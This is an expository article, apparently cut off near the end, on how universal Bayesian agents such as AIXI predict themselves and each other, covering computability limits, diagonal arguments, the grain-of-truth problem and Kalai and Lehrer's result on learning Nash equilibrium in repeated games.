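# How universal agents such as AIXI predict themselves and each other, and what follows for cooperation

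## What is a universal agent, and what changes when its world contains another one?

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that begins with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. It gives a positive probability to every hypothesis in a very wide class of computer programs, updates those probabilities with experience, and plans using the resulting mixture. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with the standard decision-theory rule of taking the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Leike (2016) recommends reading AIXI as an abstract description of a very capable learner rather than as a plan for building one.

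Most of the theory concerns a single universal agent in a world that contains no others. When the world contains a second one, the usual guarantees no longer hold, for a reason that has more to do with computability than with strategy. Explaining that reason requires some concepts from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, and some from game theory.

### The loop of actions and percepts

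At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t}=a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier steps. A policy maps any history to a probability distribution over the next action. An environment maps any history and the agent's latest action to a probability distribution over the next percept. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor commands and data packets, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward.

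Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the latest observation holds everything relevant about the past, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike drops both assumptions, so the next percept may depend on the whole history, and one mistake may permanently prevent the agent from getting good rewards. Such an environment can contain other agents with their own memories and plans. Leike still assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program, but less so for a robot whose circuits are part of the world.

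The agent receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step. The sum of rewards over infinitely many steps can be infinite, and policies whose sums are all infinite can't be ranked by them. Each step therefore gets a discount weight $\gamma_t\ge 0$, the weights have a finite sum, and the agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_t\gamma_t r_t$. With the common geometric choice $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ and $\gamma=0.9$, all steps 44 or more ahead together carry less than one per cent of the remaining weight.

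### Solomonoff induction

Set the actions aside for a moment and consider plain prediction: given the first symbols of a sequence, what comes next? Solomonoff's proposal was to treat every program as a possible explanation. Take a universal Turing machine, meaning a machine that can simulate any other, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$. A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability $2^{-10}$ and one of 20 bits with probability $2^{-20}$, so short explanations carry more weight than long ones, and none carries zero. Up to constant factors, the same prior is a weighted average of hypotheses:

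$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability under hypothesis $\nu$ that a sequence begins with $x$, and $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$.

Learning is then just Bayes' rule. Suppose hypothesis A, with weight 1/4, treats the sequence as tosses of a fair coin, and hypothesis B, with weight 1/16, predicts a 1 every time. A starts with four times B's weight. After five 1s in a row, A has assigned the data probability 1/32 and B has assigned them probability 1. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 1/128 for A and 1/16 for B, so B now has eight times A's weight, though a single 0 would reduce B's weight to zero.

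A program may enter an endless computation and never output another symbol. Suppose a program prints 0 and then tosses a coin. On heads it prints 1 and carries on, and on tails it computes forever without printing anything more. It gives the string 0 probability 1, the string 01 probability 1/2 and the string 00 probability 0, so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to only 1/2. A probability assignment that allows such a shortfall, requiring only that $\nu(x)\ge\sum_a\nu(xa)$, is called a semimeasure. No algorithm can tell in general which programs will stall, so any list of hypotheses that a machine can write down, and that leaves out no computable explanation, has to include some that do.

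### The AIXI rule

Now bring the actions back. Each hypothesis $\nu$ becomes an environment, a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. At each step AIXI takes an action

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\,a\Big],\qquad \xi=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu .$$

For each available action, the agent assumes that it takes that action and then follows the best possible policy $\pi$. It averages the discounted reward over all the environments, giving more weight to simple ones and to those that have predicted the history well, and takes the action with the highest average. Because the best later policy can respond to later percepts, the calculation already includes the value of finding things out. When a hypothesis stalls, the missing probability adds nothing to the sum, which amounts to a reward of zero from then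 on.

No policy has a higher expected reward under $\xi$ than AIXI's. But this optimality is relative to the prior, which depends on the universal machine used to measure program length. Leike shows that with some machines, AIXI sticks to a bad policy for as long as that policy yields some reward.

### What a mixture guarantees

We expect such an agent to learn because the mixture it predicts with dominates each hypothesis in the mixture. A predictor $Q$ dominates a hypothesis $P$ if there is a constant $c>0$ such that $Q(x)\ge c\,P(x)$ for every finite string $x$. Any mixture satisfies this for each of its members, with $c$ equal to the member's prior weight, because the other terms in the sum cannot be negative.

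David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that under dominance (a slightly weaker condition is enough) the predictor merges with the truth. As data from $P$ accumulate, the gap between the conditional probabilities of $Q$ and $P$ shrinks to zero with $P$-probability 1, for every event at once, however far in the future. The predictor therefore ends up right about the next symbol and about claims like "every raven still to come will be black", which no finite run of data could prove.

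Dominance also caps the price of learning. Measure the loss at each step by the number of bits by which $Q$ undershoots the true probability of the symbol that comes up. Over $n$ steps these losses telescope into a single ratio:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}=\log_2\frac{P(x_{1:n})}{Q(x_{1:n})}\le\log_2\frac{1}{c}.$$

The total loss, and so its expected value, never exceeds minus the logarithm of the true hypothesis's prior weight, however long the sequence runs.

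Suppose the true program has prior weight 1/1024, or $2^{-10}$. The predictor then loses at most 10 bits in total, which over a million symbols averages at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol. If the true program is deterministic, the bound also limits the number of mistakes, as Leike notes. A predictor that always guesses its most probable symbol is wrong only when it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, and it loses at least one bit each time, so it makes at most ten mistakes. The bound doesn't restrict when they happen, however. The tenth may come after a very long run of correct guesses, and Leike points out that Solomonoff's predictor converges more slowly than any computable rate.

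The guarantees are narrower for an agent that acts. Its predictions converge to the truth about the policy it follows, so it comes to estimate the value of its own behaviour correctly. It gets no data about actions it never takes, and may stay wrong about them indefinitely. In every case, the true environment must have positive prior weight. If the weight is zero, the bound is infinite, and Bayes' rule can't raise the weight because zero times any likelihood is zero.

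### Three grades of computability

A universal agent gives positive weight only to environments in its class of hypotheses, and which environments the class includes depends on their computability. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, sort functions into grades by how well a program can approximate their values, and three of these grades matter here.

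A quantity is computable if a program can estimate it to any requested accuracy, as with π. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to it, even if there is no way to tell how close each bound is. The standard example is Solomonoff's $M(x)$, which can be approximated by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight to a total when it finishes printing $x$. The total never decreases, but we can't tell how far it is from $M(x)$ because other programs might still print $x$.

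A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce successive estimates that converge to it, even if they rise and fall along the way and give no indication of how close they are. The conditional probability $M(xy)/M(x)$, which a predictor needs in practice, is limit-computable. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall, and the conditional probability is not lower semicomputable. Leike likens a limit-computable function to an algorithm that one can interrupt at any time for a provisional answer, and whose answers eventually become good.

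AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, a class that includes every computable one. Nothing in known physics suggests an environment outside this class. Leike observes that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy holds only a finite amount of information.

### Several agents acting at once

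As Wyeth and colleagues use the term, a game extends the loop to $n$ agents, which all act simultaneously at each step. The game takes the history and all $n$ actions and returns a percept to each agent. An agent sees only its own actions and percepts, though a percept may reveal what the others did. Game theorists call an agent a player, a policy a strategy and a reward a payoff.

Two small games are standard test cases. In each cell below, the first number is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's.

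| Prisoner's dilemma | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Matching pennies | Agent 2 shows heads | Agent 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Dividing these payoffs by 3 scales them to the range 0 to 1 without changing either agent's choices. In matching pennies, agent 1 wins if the coins match and agent 2 wins if they differ.

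For any one agent, the game and the other agents' policies together form a single personal environment. Suppose two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each seeing the other's moves, and agent 2 plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying agent 1's previous action. Agent 1 then faces a machine with one bit of memory. After a round in which agent 1 cooperated, cooperating gives it a reward of 2 and defecting gives 3. After a round in which it defected, cooperating gives 0 and defecting gives 1. This describes agent 1's environment without referring to a second player. If agent 2 instead cooperates at random with probability 0.7, defecting gives agent 1 a reward of 3 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3 in every round. In general, we construct an agent's personal environment by running the game and the other agents' policies together and averaging over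 everything the agent cannot see. Wyeth and colleagues show that the resulting environment depends only on the actions the agent takes, not on its policy.

A best response is a policy that maximises the agent's expected reward in its personal environment. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the others, so that no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response whatever the other agent does, because it yields 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

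Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed actions, since the loser would always rather switch. If agent 2 shows heads with probability $q$, agent 1 wins with probability $q$ by showing heads and $1-q$ by showing tails, so it should favour one side unless $q$ is exactly 1/2. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, so in the only equilibrium both agents toss fair coins and each wins half the time. When the agents depart only slightly from equilibrium, neither can gain much by switching. If agent 2 shows heads 51 per cent of the time, agent 1 wins with probability 0.51 by always showing heads and 0.50 by tossing a coin. Tossing a coin is within 0.01 of the best agent 1 can do, which makes it an $\varepsilon$-best response for $\varepsilon=0.01$. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, every agent plays an $\varepsilon$-best response.

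Repeating the game adds equilibria. Against tit for tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 in every round, while an agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 3, then 0, then 2 again. With geometric discounting, cooperating earns $2+2\gamma$ over the first two rounds and defecting once earns 3, so cooperating earns at least as much when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. Two agents this patient that both play tit for tat are in a Nash equilibrium. Two agents that always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, with half the reward. A proof that agents reach equilibrium therefore does not show whether they cooperate.

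### The hypothesis that AIXI lacks

If the game and the other agents' policies are computable, a program can simulate them all together, so the personal environment is computable too and AIXI's mixture includes it. AIXI's predictions therefore merge with the play of tit for tat, or of any learning algorithm that an ordinary computer can run. A learning opponent can keep changing its behaviour without harming these predictions, because the hypothesis in the mixture is the learning algorithm itself, which stays the same. This is an advantage over much of reinforcement learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard methods assume a stationary world and do poorly when other agents are also learning.

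Meulemans and colleagues describe an infinite regress that arises when an agent faces an equally capable opponent. To predict the opponent accurately, the agent must allow for the opponent's predictions of the agent, which in turn allow for the agent's predictions of the opponent, and so on. For two AIXIs, this regress appears as a computability problem. Leike proves that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. It is not lower semicomputable either. After any history, AIXI picks one action from a finite set, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. If AIXI were lower semicomputable, a program could eventually confirm every true statement of the form "after this history, AIXI takes action $a$". Running that program on all the actions in parallel would always yield a confirmation eventually, and this would compute AIXI, which is impossible.

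If agent 2 is AIXI and its actions affect agent 1's percepts, agent 1's personal environment is not lower semicomputable. If agent 1 is also AIXI, its mixture does not include that environment. Leike explains that AIXI is at a higher level of computability than its environment, so the environment cannot contain other AIXIs. Accepting slightly worse actions narrows this gap but does not close it. Leike shows that a limit-computable policy can come within any fixed $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's optimum, but limit-computable is still one level above the environments AIXI considers.

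When two AIXIs play matching pennies against each other, neither has a hypothesis for the opponent it actually faces. In game-theoretic terms, neither prior contains a grain of truth, so the merging theorem and the bound on total loss do not apply. AIXI might still predict well if its opponent's play happened to follow a pattern that some ordinary program also produces. But no theorem guarantees this, and each side in matching pennies has reason to avoid predictable patterns.

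## Why can no computable predictor cover a world that contains it?

AIXI has no hypothesis for an opponent like itself. A short proof shows that no choice of hypotheses solves this problem for predictors that a computer can run.

### The diagonal argument

Let $p$ be any computable predictor, a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. We can write a second program that contains a copy of $p$ and prints symbols forever. At each step, it runs $p$ on everything it has printed so far, starting with the empty sequence, and prints whichever symbol $p$ rates less likely, or 0 if there is a tie.

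The output is a computable sequence, because $p$ always returns an answer. But $p$ never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per step. The probability it gives to the first $n$ symbols is at most $2^{-n}$, while the hypothesis that describes the second program gives them probability 1. For $p$ to dominate that hypothesis, some positive constant $c$ would have to satisfy $c\le 2^{-n}$ for every $n$, and none does. (A program can't always tell whether a computable number is exactly 1/2, but good estimates are enough to keep $p$ from doing noticeably better than chance.)

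Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the probability of a 1 as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ symbols. It starts at 1/2, so the second program prints 0. The estimate falls to 1/3, so the program prints 1, which returns the estimate to 1/2, and the cycle repeats. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is therefore 010101…, a pattern that is easy to continue. Adding alternating patterns to the predictor's hypotheses would make it a different program, and a different sequence would defeat it.

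Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal inductive logic. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reconstructs the argument as a conflict between two conditions on a universal prediction method, that it should eventually detect every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable. The diagonal sequence shows that no method meets both.

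Solomonoff's mixture $M$ dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure and is itself one, but a predictor needs the conditional probabilities of $M$, and Sterkenburg shows that a variant of the diagonal argument applies to them. If they were lower semicomputable, a program could eventually confirm every true statement of the form "the next symbol is 1 with probability above 1/2". A second program could then search for a run of 1s after which the first program confirms this statement, print that run followed by a 0, and repeat the search from the end of the sequence printed so far.

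Each search succeeds, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable, and $M$ learns every computable sequence. The full output is therefore computable, so $M$ should learn it. But $M$ assigns a 1 probability above 1/2 before each of infinitely many 0s. This contradiction shows that the conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg adds that the problem recurs for limit-computable predictors and still more powerful ones, since the same two arguments work at every higher level.

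The construction also gives a winning strategy for matching pennies. Suppose agent 1, who wins if the coins match, uses $p$ to predict agent 2's coin and shows the likelier side. Agent 2 has agent 1's code, runs it on the history so far, and shows the other side. It wins every round, and experience doesn't help agent 1, because agent 2's copy learns from the same history. Agent 1 could toss a fair coin and win half the time, but then it would be giving up on prediction. (Reflective oracles block the diagonal argument by randomising the predictions themselves.)

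### Forecasts that are right on average

A forecaster might aim lower and try only to be calibrated, so that it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster must be certain, by its own prior, of being calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, needed one page to show that no prior makes this true in every possible world. Suppose that after a forecast of $x$ it rains with probability

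$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+\tfrac12 & \text{if } x\le\tfrac12,\\ 1-x & \text{if } x>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

It then rains on 80 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and on 10 per cent of those with a 90 per cent forecast. Since $f(x)$ never equals $x$, any forecast that the forecaster keeps using is wrong on average.

No forecasting system can achieve even a much weaker form of calibration on every sequence. Belot, citing Oakes and a 1985 comment by Dawid, considers a test that only separates days with forecasts of at least 50 per cent from the rest. An adversary can make any system fail this test by making it rain on every day with a forecast below 50 per cent and on no others.

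Both results hold whether or not the forecaster is computable, but if it is uncomputable, the adversary may have to be uncomputable too. Solomonoff's predictor learns any sequence that a computable adversary could produce, but an adversary able to work out its forecasts could defeat it.

### How large a good predictor must be

Could a short program at least learn all the reasonably simple sequences? Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that it could not. Legg's predictors name a single next symbol, and a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Let $K(\omega)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence $\omega$, and $K(p)$ the length of the shortest program that computes the same predictions as $p$. Let $P_n$ be the set of computable predictors that learn every sequence of complexity at most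 $n$. Then, for some constant $c$ that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$,

$$p\in P_n\;\Longrightarrow\;K(p)\ge n-c .$$

The diagonal program consists of $p$ and a few lines that invert $p$'s output, so the program's sequence $\omega$ has complexity at most $K(p)+c$. But $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, and it is wrong about every symbol of $\omega$, so $\omega$ must have complexity greater than $n$. Hence $K(p)+c>n$.

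Legg also shows that a predictor of about $n$ bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel and follows one that agrees with the data. Some of these programs stall, and no general test identifies them, so Legg writes into the predictor the number $h$ of these programs that print forever. To predict symbol $k+1$, the predictor waits until $h$ programs have printed $k+1$ symbols, and then chooses one of them that matches the data. For large enough $k$, only the programs that print forever print that many symbols before the wait ends, and the data have ruled out the wrong ones. Because $h$ is less than $2^{n+1}$, writing it down takes about $n$ bits, plus a term that grows like $\log n$.

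This proves that the predictor exists without giving the value of $h$. Legg also proves that, for any formal system of mathematics that proves only true statements, there is a value of $n$ beyond which the system can't prove that any particular program belongs to $P_n$. Suppose it could, and write a program that goes through all proofs in order until it finds one of the form "$p$ belongs to $P_n$", then prints $p$. This search program contains only a fixed amount of code and the number $n$, so it would describe $p$ in roughly $\log_2 n$ bits. But every member of $P_n$ needs about $n$ bits, which is a contradiction for large $n$. Legg estimates that the limit is around $n=1000$ for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine.

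Complexity alone doesn't make a sequence hard to predict. A predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. Legg also describes one fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose $n$th symbol takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute for all sufficiently large $n$. The sequences that require large predictors therefore take an extremely long time to compute.

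### Two programs that simulate each other

In the matching pennies example, only agent 2 had the other's code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider what happens when each agent has the other's complete source code, which a standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's makes possible.

Agent 1 starts by running agent 2's program to see what agent 2 will do. The simulated agent 2 starts by running agent 1's program, which starts by running agent 2's, and so on. Each simulation waits for a result from the one inside it, and there is no innermost simulation to supply one, so neither agent ever shows a coin. This regress occurs only if both agents simulate each other. If agent 2 plays tit for tat instead, its program soon halts, and agent 1 can compute a best response.

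A time limit would stop the regress, but it would not give both agents what they want. Suppose agent 1 abandons its simulation after a million steps and shows heads. If agent 2 has a limit of ten million steps, it can run agent 1's program to the end and win. If the limits are equal, neither simulation finishes, and both agents make a default choice without having predicted anything.

In matching pennies, two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other correctly, even with a faster method than simulation. Every outcome has a loser, and a loser that had predicted correctly would have shown the other side. This problem is separate from that of mutual simulation never ending. If the game is changed so that both agents win when the coins match, some outcomes are consistent with correct predictions by both, such as heads and heads, but two agents that simulate each other will still run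 forever.

The game theorist Ken Binmore, quoted by Fallenstein and colleagues, concluded that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly from their code, but not if it is also playing the game. Extra computing power doesn't change this if both sides get it. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A machine with one can predict every ordinary machine but not, in general, another machine with a halting oracle.

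### Why AIXI is harder to compute than its mixture

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) turns the diagonal sequence into an environment. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture. AIXI never deviates, and its predictions about its own policy converge to the truth, so the value it expects from carrying on falls towards 0 and eventually below $w$. But the environment assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, so its weight is still at least $w$, and deviating would be worth at least $w$. AIXI would then be passing up a better action, which contradicts its definition.

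The mixture $\xi$ itself is easier to compute. Like $M$, it is a sum of terms with increasing lower bounds, so it is lower semicomputable. But planning requires its conditional probabilities, which, like those of $M$, are only limit-computable, so the expected reward of each action is limit-computable at best.

The agent must then pick the action with the highest value. If two actions have exactly equal values, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing forever, and a program that always picks the higher estimate will never stop switching. If the program instead switches only when another action's estimate is higher by more than some fixed amount, it stops switching once the estimates have nearly converged. The action it settles on may be slightly suboptimal, and allowing this makes $\varepsilon$-optimal agents easier to compute than exactly optimal ones.

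The definition of expected reward matters too. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stalls, and another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future with no further reward. Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition counts only rewards in histories that never end, so it favours the second action, whereas the rule given earlier counts every reward the agent receives and favours the first. Leike and Hutter prove the following upper bounds, where "one level higher" means limit-computable for a program with a halting oracle, and "two levels higher" repeats that step.

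| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never stalls | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | One level higher | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with an infinite future, counting every reward | One level higher | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with an infinite future, counting only endless histories | Two levels higher | One level higher |

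Leike and Hutter show that with some universal machines, even the $\varepsilon$-optimal version of the agent in the last row is not limit-computable. Their lower bounds also show that exactly optimal AIXI that counts every reward is not computable, but they do not rule out that it is limit-computable.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"No computable predictor learns every computable sequence" is a theorem. It covers every program that makes predictions and involves no rewards or choices.

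It is also a theorem that AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class, but the theorem concerns one particular class. It doesn't follow from the class being large, since Solomonoff's mixture belongs to the class it averages over. It also doesn't hold for every Bayesian agent. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the optimal responses to beliefs over that class. The paper describes this as unusual, because a Bayesian agent normally has to be more powerful than its environment.

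A program that always defects can also contain the correct statement that it will defect, so it is false that no program can know its choice before deciding. We can prove only that a definite prediction of an agent's action is wrong if the agent reads it and then does the opposite. Whether the agent has a reason to do the opposite depends on its goals and on the game. An agent can also be uncertain about its own actions without contradiction. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues define assign probabilities to their own future actions and update them from experience. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe another agent, Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment.

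### Does a missing hypothesis lead to bad predictions?

Sometimes a predictor can succeed without a hypothesis that is exactly right, because one in its class is close enough. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is $r$, an uncomputable number near 1/2. No hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture $M$ describes this coin exactly, but $M$ includes a hypothesis for every rational probability of heads. Predicting with a fraction within 0.001 of $r$ adds only about three millionths of a bit of log loss per toss on average, and closer fractions add less. Leike notes that $M$ still predicts the tosses successfully, although it doesn't merge with every such coin in the strong sense that covers events arbitrarily far ahead.

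Sterkenburg shows that a version of the cap on total loss holds for every data sequence, whatever its source. A mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. If an agent playing matching pennies gives prior weight $2^{-10}$ to the hypothesis that its opponent tosses a fair coin, its total loss over $n$ rounds is at most $n+10$ bits, whoever the opponent is.

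But a small prediction loss doesn't guarantee a good reward. Suppose agent 1 gives heads a probability just above 1/2 and shows heads, while an opponent that can work out this choice shows tails. Agent 1's prediction loss is then barely more than one bit per round. If its departures from 1/2 shrink fast enough, for example as $1/t^2$ at round $t$, the excess loss stays finite. The bound therefore allows agent 1 to lose every round while expecting to win about half of them.

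Data from outside the class can spoil even predictions that look trivial. Wyeth and Hutter apply an earlier result about an uncomputable sequence in which every second symbol copies the one before. The probability that the universal mixture assigns to the copies does not converge to 1. This failure requires an adversary to choose the other symbols, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether an agent's own actions would ever cause it. Rescaling the mixture's predictions to sum to 1 at each step also removes the failure.

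Any predictor we can run is computable, so the diagonal argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise argues that no computable approximation behaves as Solomonoff's predictor does in the long run. But the diagonal opponent has to run the predictor before each move, so it needs more computing time than the predictor. A predictor with far more computing time than its opponents can avoid being defeated this way, and Legg's fixed predictor for sequences that take little computation is an extreme case. When two agents have equal computing time, neither can run the other's program to the end before acting, and the diagonal argument doesn't show how well they will predict each other.

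## When do Bayesian players learn to predict each other, and why are the beliefs they need hard to find?

Two agents that cannot simulate each other may still learn from watching each other play. Economists studied this possibility in the early 1990s to learn how players who start without a shared plan could reach a Nash equilibrium. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players will reach one if none of them has ruled out what the others are doing. Much of the later work is about how difficult that condition is to meet.

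### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The agents in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) repeat a one-round game forever. Each agent sees everyone's actions and knows its own reward for every combination of actions, but need not know the others' rewards. It starts with a probability distribution over the policies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer studied hidden actions and unknown rewards in 1995.

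We can represent such a belief as a single policy. For example, if agent 1 thinks that agent 2 either always shows heads or always shows tails, with equal probability, it makes the same predictions as if it thought that agent 2 would toss a fair coin once and repeat the result forever. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the agents' actual policies, and let $\beta_2$ be the policy that represents agent 1's belief about agent 2. Let $P$ be the probability distribution over infinite plays when the agents use $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $Q_1$ be the distribution that agent 1 expects, in which agent 2 uses $\beta_2$ instead of $\pi_2$.

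Agent 1's belief contains a grain of truth if it gives $\pi_2$ some prior probability $w>0$. One in a million is enough. It follows that

$$Q_1(A)\ge w\,P(A)\quad\text{for every event }A,$$

so agent 1's expectations dominate the truth. The theorem needs slightly less, namely that every event with positive probability under $P$ also has positive probability under $Q_1$, and that the same holds for agent 2's expectations.

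If both agents satisfy this condition and play best responses to their beliefs, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is, with probability 1, a round after which their play is always $\varepsilon$-like that of some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. "$\varepsilon$-like" has an exact meaning. Let $P$ now stand for the distribution over the agents' future play, given the history so far, and $R$ for the distribution that the equilibrium produces. There must be a set $S$ of infinite plays that has probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ under both, such that

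$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R(A)\le P(A)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,R(A)\quad\text{for every event }A\text{ within }S.$$

This requirement is strict because $A$ can be an event about the entire future. For example, tossing a fair coin forever is not 0.1-like tossing a coin with a 51 per cent chance of heads, since the long-run frequencies of heads almost surely differ.

The proof first uses the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins to show that each agent's predictions about future play converge to the truth. It then shows that good predictions lead to equilibrium play. If the predictions are exactly right, each agent is playing a best response to a belief that is correct about everything that will happen, but that may be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. For example, two patient agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma might both cooperate unconditionally, each believing that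 the other would punish a single defection by defecting forever. Neither would really do so, so either could gain by defecting, and their policies are not a Nash equilibrium. But they cooperate in every round, just like two agents that really would punish, and those two are in equilibrium with the rewards used earlier if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2.

The general construction works the same way. It keeps the actual play but replaces each agent's response to a deviation with the response that the deviating agent expected. Each agent then faces the consequences it already expected, so none gains by deviating. The agents must be able to see each other's actions, because the response depends on who deviated. When the predictions are only nearly right, expected rewards change only slightly, because discounting makes the distant future unimportant and the errors about nearer rounds are small.

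The theorem therefore describes the agents' play, and their policies need not be in equilibrium. The theorem also depends on the infinite horizon. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not guarantee approximate equilibrium play in long but finite games. Norman (2022) notes in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that convergence to exact equilibria can fail under this strict notion of closeness, although it holds under weaker ones.

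### A class that contains its own best responses

Any countable class of policies has a prior that gives every member positive weight, and an agent with that prior learns to predict any opponent from the class. The harder part is finding a class that contains the opponent's policy. The opponent is also Bayesian and plays a best response to its own prior, so the class must contain the best responses to priors over the class.

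Wyeth and colleagues restate Kalai and Lehrer's example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let $g_t$ be the policy that cooperates until round $t$ or until either agent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The policy $g_\infty$ never defects first. Game theorists call these grim-trigger policies, and the class consists of $g_1,g_2,g_3,\dots$ and $g_\infty$.

Under any prior over this class, the best response once either agent has defected is to defect forever, because every policy in the class then does the same. Defecting earns 1 per round instead of 0. Before any defection, the only possible history is one in which both agents have always cooperated. An agent therefore only has to choose the round in which it will defect if nobody has done so before, which may be never, and the resulting policy is always one of the $g_t$.

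Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and agent 1 believes that agent 2 follows $g_\infty$ with probability $p$ and $g_5$ otherwise. Agent 1 should cooperate through round 3, since agent 2 is sure to cooperate in the next round. From round 4 on, agent 1's main options have the following values, with round 4's reward undiscounted.

| Agent 1's plan | Against $g_\infty$ | Against $g_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Defect from round 4 | 12 | 12 |
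| Defect from round 5 | 12.8 | 11 |
| Cooperate until agent 2 defects | 20 | 10.1 |

Cooperating is best if $p$ is above about 0.19. Below that, agent 1 defects in round 4 to pre-empt agent 2, and both agents defect forever after, even if agent 2 would never have defected first. Leike and colleagues point out that two Bayesian agents of this kind always end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, depending on their priors. Both outcomes are equilibrium play.

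### What goes wrong when the class grows

Tit for tat is not in this class, and Leike and colleagues note that if it is added, the best responses fall outside the class. For example, agent 1 might instead believe that agent 2 plays $g_5$ with probability 0.8 and tit for tat with probability 0.2. No strategy in the enlarged class does better for agent 1 than cooperating until agent 2 defects, which is worth 20 against tit for tat and 10.1 against $g_5$, or 12.08 on average.

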